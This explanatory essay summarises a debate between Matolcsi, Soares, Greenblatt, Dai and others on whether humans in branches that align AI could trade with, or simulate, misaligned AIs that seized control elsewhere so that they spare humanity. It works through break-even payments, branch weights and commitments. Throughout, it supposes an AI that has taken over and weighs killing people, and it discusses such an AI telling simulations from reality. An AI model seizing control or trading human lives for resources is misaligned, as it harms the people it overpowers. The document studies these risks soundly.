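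Assume that all the universes are the same size, and that the AI values each extra planet as much as the last, in whichever branch it lies. Assume also that it either chooses the best policy or treats its choice as evidence about what the people do. It then gains A × d × y by sparing the humans and loses T × c, so sparing them is better when

y > (T/A) × (c/d).

Soares stated a similar condition in the discussion under Matolcsi's post. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth taking when 1/(X × Y) is more than what the AI gives up. The table shows how the break-even offer depends on each assumption, using Matolcsi's figure of 10^-8 of the universe for a year's delay.

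| Weight of aligned to takeover branches | Rise in the chance of payment (d) | AI's cost | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | one planet | one planet |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | one planet | two planets |
| 1 to 9 | 0.5 | one planet | 18 planets |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | a year's delay | 9 × 10^-8 of the universe |
| 1 to 9 | 0.5 | a year's delay | 1.8 × 10^-7 of the universe |
| 1 to a billion | 1 | one planet | a billion planets |
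| 1 to a billion | 1 | a year's delay | ten universes |

A payment of ten planets is enough in the first two rows but not in the third. Matolcsi says he made the number up and that the winners would increase it if their success turned out to have been unlikely. He expects that enough people care about their families' survival to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's resources. That amount covers a year's delay in the fourth row but not in the fifth. In the last row no payment is enough, although the same people could easily pay for a single planet.

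Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion, offered what he considered conservative figures. If evolved life controls 1 percent of everything and uses a millionth of that to save others, it can offer 10^-8 of all resources. This is vastly more than a planet's worth of resources, but only just enough to make up for a year's delay.

The people have a break-even point too. Suppose they value a spared Earth in a takeover branch as much as V planets of their own, and let y be the number of planets they give the AI in return. If each side predicts the other perfectly, the people gain when A × y is less than T × V. Both sides can therefore gain whenever V is larger than the AI's loss from sparing Earth, also counted in planets. The branch weights determine how many planets the people must give, and they prevent a deal only when that is more than the people own.

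The deal is a bad one for someone who thinks that value grows in proportion to the resources people control, because V is then about one. Matolcsi accepts this and has some sympathy for that view, but he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Soares suggested that the survivors might prefer to keep everything, because one large flourishing universe could be worth more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could supply the resources for the whole scheme from its own share.

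Another participant asked why the survivors shouldn't just recreate the lost people in their own universe, which would be much easier. That would satisfy someone who only wants such people to exist somewhere, but the trade depends on people who want those in the other branch to go on living there.

### Whether enough branches can pay

A 20 percent chance that humanity succeeds at aligning AI doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. Soares thought the outcome was probably already settled by facts that people don't yet know, including how hard alignment is. Suppose people succeed in 99 percent of branches if alignment is easy and in 1 percent if it is hard. Someone who considers easy and hard equally likely gives success a probability of one half. But if alignment is hard, there are 99 takeover branches for every aligned one, and the break-even trade is 99 planets in the aligned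 branch for one in each takeover branch, instead of one for one.

An AI that has taken over may learn that alignment was hard. It then has to decide whether to use the odds of 1 to 99 or the earlier odds of 1 to 1. This is the same problem as with a digit of pi, because the difficulty of alignment may be largely a mathematical fact.

Soares considered a much smaller weight for the aligned branches. If humanity were 75 fair quantum coin tosses away from success, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would succeed, and people there couldn't secure even one star for the others by trading everything they had. Matolcsi replied that the offer could also come from people in branches that split from ours earlier, for example 200 years ago, as long as their civilization was similar enough to make the same kind of offer.

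Soares thought this only replaced one difficulty with another. People in branches that split off recently would care most about the humans who are about to die, but nearly all of those branches fail to align AI too. More of the branches that split off long ago may succeed, but the people there have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to choose this one.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered with an argument about Soares's own career. If his work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, then so did the chance events that led to his birth instead of a sibling's. A few quantum events decades ago can therefore change the odds by far more than one part in 10^22. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, but said he had meant the figure as the point at which the trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. The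 argument seems sound for branches that split off decades ago, but it doesn't establish that enough of them succeed to trade for a year's delay.

Greenblatt also proposed including other species among those who would give up resources to save the losers. Suppose three species on different planets each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI. If those that keep control always save those that lose it, a species dies only when all three lose control, so its risk of dying falls from one half to one eighth. Each species would want to join before it knew whether it would keep control.

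Soares compared this to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy people to share the risk of cancer. A competent species can work out that it was never in much danger and decline. Greenblatt replied that declining on those grounds is like refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging after looking up a digit of pi. But Soares thought that a species' competence, unlike a distant digit, is closely tied to its ability to reason. He concluded that an offer deserves suspicion if the species must judge it without using what it knows about its own competence.

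He also expected the failures to be correlated. If most species like humanity cannot solve alignment, pooling their risks helps little, because few will survive to keep their side of the trade. Greenblatt thought that even in bad cases more than one in a thousand would survive, which he considered easily enough to save the rest. A post from May 2025 discusses whether civilizations should randomize their approaches if one survivor can rescue others. Civilizations that tried different approaches would be less likely to fail together.

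### Whether the payers can find the right humans

The survivors can imagine a huge number of civilizations that might have failed, most of which never existed in any branch. Soares argued that the survivors would therefore waste nearly all their payments. If only one in 2^k of the civilizations they imagine is real, the break-even payment rises by a factor of 2^k, which is about 10^15 for k = 50. He called this excess uncertainty leftover entropy and compared it to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas today, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backward.

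Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as uncertain. If evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulations in each, an AI that knows only this should give itself a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then notices many details, such as the strength of gravity and its creator's name, but it can't tell whether they are more likely in real or simulated worlds, so they shouldn't change its estimate. The simulated AIs don't have to match the real one, as long as neither can tell whether it is simulated.

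The two men began arranging a $100 bet on the argument, to be settled by judges, but Soares conceded before they agreed on the terms. He accepted that the survivors' wide range of guesses wouldn't by itself stop real AIs from taking the deal. He added that the survivors could also get a real sample by waiting for a nearby alien species to build an unaligned AI.

Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner could distinguish real worlds from simulated ones, and Soares then partly qualified the concession. He agreed that a superintelligence could be very hard to fool, and that if the survivors couldn't fool it, their offers would get them much less, except in dealings with real aliens nearby. Matolcsi's third step is meant to avoid this problem by requiring the AI to bind itself while it is still easy to fool.

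A related objection is that there are too many possible AIs to compensate. One commenter assumed that specifying an AI's goal takes 100 bits, which allows about 10^30 goals, and concluded that compensating every AI would take more planets than exist. Matolcsi replied that the survivors in each branch could use a quantum device to choose one goal at random. Each AI would then receive compensation in few aligned branches, but it also takes over in equally few branches, so the fractions cancel and the break-even amount stays the same.

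### Other bidders

In the same discussion, Soares pointed out that AIs could make offers too. An AI in another failed branch might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI would outbid people for the Earth. If it values every planet equally, it has no special interest in this one, whereas some people would give up a lot for it.

An AI that has already taken over could also simulate its earlier self and reward the copies that ignore the humans. One commenter argued that it could easily run more simulations than the few human survivors could. Matolcsi answered that the reward takes more resources than the simulations, so the AI would still have to offer more than the humans, and it has less reason to care about the Earth than they do.

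Competition is a greater problem for Matolcsi's more ambitious proposal. He suggested that an AI that cares only about its own survival might hand over almost the whole universe if the simulators guaranteed to keep it running. But anyone else who can run simulations can offer the AI the same guarantee, and he came to agree that this version would probably fail.

Soares still expected any rescue to come from aliens who bought stored copies of human minds for reasons people might not like. He and Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than trade to save anyone. As a wild guess, Greenblatt gave trade or insurance a 35 percent chance of making a difference if kindness hadn't already secured most of what could be bought.

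### Whether the AI would reason this way, and what it could predict

Matolcsi warns that the plan could fail because an AI might not take the argument seriously, and imagines one refusing to give up a visible planet for a reward from simulators it can't see. But if an AI accepted every such offer, others could exploit it before it took over.

Greenblatt raised a more specific problem about timing. The AI gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just afterward, when it may still be bad at predicting what people in other branches would do. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to their handing over the planets they offer. If the branches have equal weight, this only doubles what the AI needs to be offered to break even, from one planet to two, so an offer of ten is still attractive. But if the AI would have assigned one half whatever those people were going to do,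 handing over the planets doesn't make it more likely to spare anyone. They then have no reason to do so, and an AI that can work this out should expect nothing from them.

The trade can therefore work only if the AI responds to something that distinguishes people who would keep their side of it from people who wouldn't. Matolcsi hopes public statements will help. He wrote his post partly so that a future AI might read it and conclude that similar people in more successful branches had made the same plans.

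### Whether to promise now

In the first comment on Matolcsi's post, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris advised against committing to the scheme. He thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once superintelligent AI arrives, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seems good. He thought acausal trade could be dangerous and saw no need to make strong commitments in ignorance. The danger resembles that of a commitment race.

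Wei Dai replied that people couldn't commit to the scheme even if they wanted to, because nothing they do today would bind their later selves. He said the argument is much weaker without a commitment, whether people can't make one or choose not to, because nobody knows what the winners will decide.

Matolcsi wanted to make a promise because he didn't trust his later self. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice. A million years after a success, his friends will be safe and the planets may seem too valuable to give up. Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and, as an adult, ignores the vow. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million that way. Dai doubted it, because people value extra money less as they get richer, while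 winners who want to fill the universe with good things could value the last planet as much as the first.

When asked how this fitted with his support for updateless decision theory, Dai said that he no longer fully endorsed the theory but still preferred it to any other specific approach. He added that if his later self followed something like it, he would do so because he judged it right at the time, not because of an earlier commitment. Matolcsi eventually settled on a weaker promise. He said that if humanity wins, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was, and he will argue for the scheme and contribute resources to it unless a serious reason against it has emerged.

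The updateless view recommends that a winner who made no promise still carry out the winner's side of the trade if that was the best policy by the winner's starting beliefs, even if the takeover branches never existed. If those beliefs gave equal weight to alignment being easy or hard, the winner still uses odds of 1 to 1 after learning that it was easy. The winner has to accept deals that rest on ignorance of a mathematical fact and value the humans in the other branches enough to justify what the winner gives up.

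If people are bound only by commitments they actually made, the winners owe nothing. Under time-slice rationality, even Matolcsi's promise would count for little. To bind the winners, people would have to do something that their later selves couldn't undo, such as building the policy into the AI that manages their resources. Dai strongly opposes building updateless decision theory into AIs in this way, because the AIs might then never abandon it.

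A winner who relies on correlated choices may pay without any promise, but only if the takeover branches exist and paying is evidence that the AIs there spare people. Suppose there are as many takeover branches as aligned ones, the price is ten planets, and paying raises the chance that those AIs spare the humans by one percentage point. The winner should pay if a spared Earth is worth more than 1,000 planets to it. But if the winner learns that alignment was easy and that people succeeded in 99 percent of branches, far fewer people are left to save, and a spared Earth would have to be worth more than 99,000 planets unless the winners lower the price.
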